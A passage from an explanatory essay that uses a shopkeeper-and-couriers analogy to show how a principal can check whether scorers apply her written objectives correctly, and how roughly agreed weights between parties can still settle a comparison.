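The shopkeeper can check the written objectives and their application by scoring a random sample of each courier's days herself, before she sees anyone else's scores. A second consultant scores the same days using only her written objectives. If the two consultants agree with each other but not with her, the written objectives are probably wrong. If the second consultant agrees with her and the first does not, the first is misapplying them. Her scores also provide the labels needed to correct for the first consultant's error rates on each courier. The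 check assumes that her scores reflect what she wants. No further observation can prove this, but she can score some days twice to see whether her scores are consistent.

Many disagreements will be too small to matter. A beats B whenever an evening delivery is worth less than 8, so it makes no difference whether she means 6.5 or 7.

The weights for several agents can't be found from a sample of deliveries, so the shopkeeper and the florist have to agree on them, though perhaps only roughly. If they accept that his scores, on his first scale, should count between one and one and a half times as much as hers, A has the higher total throughout that range.
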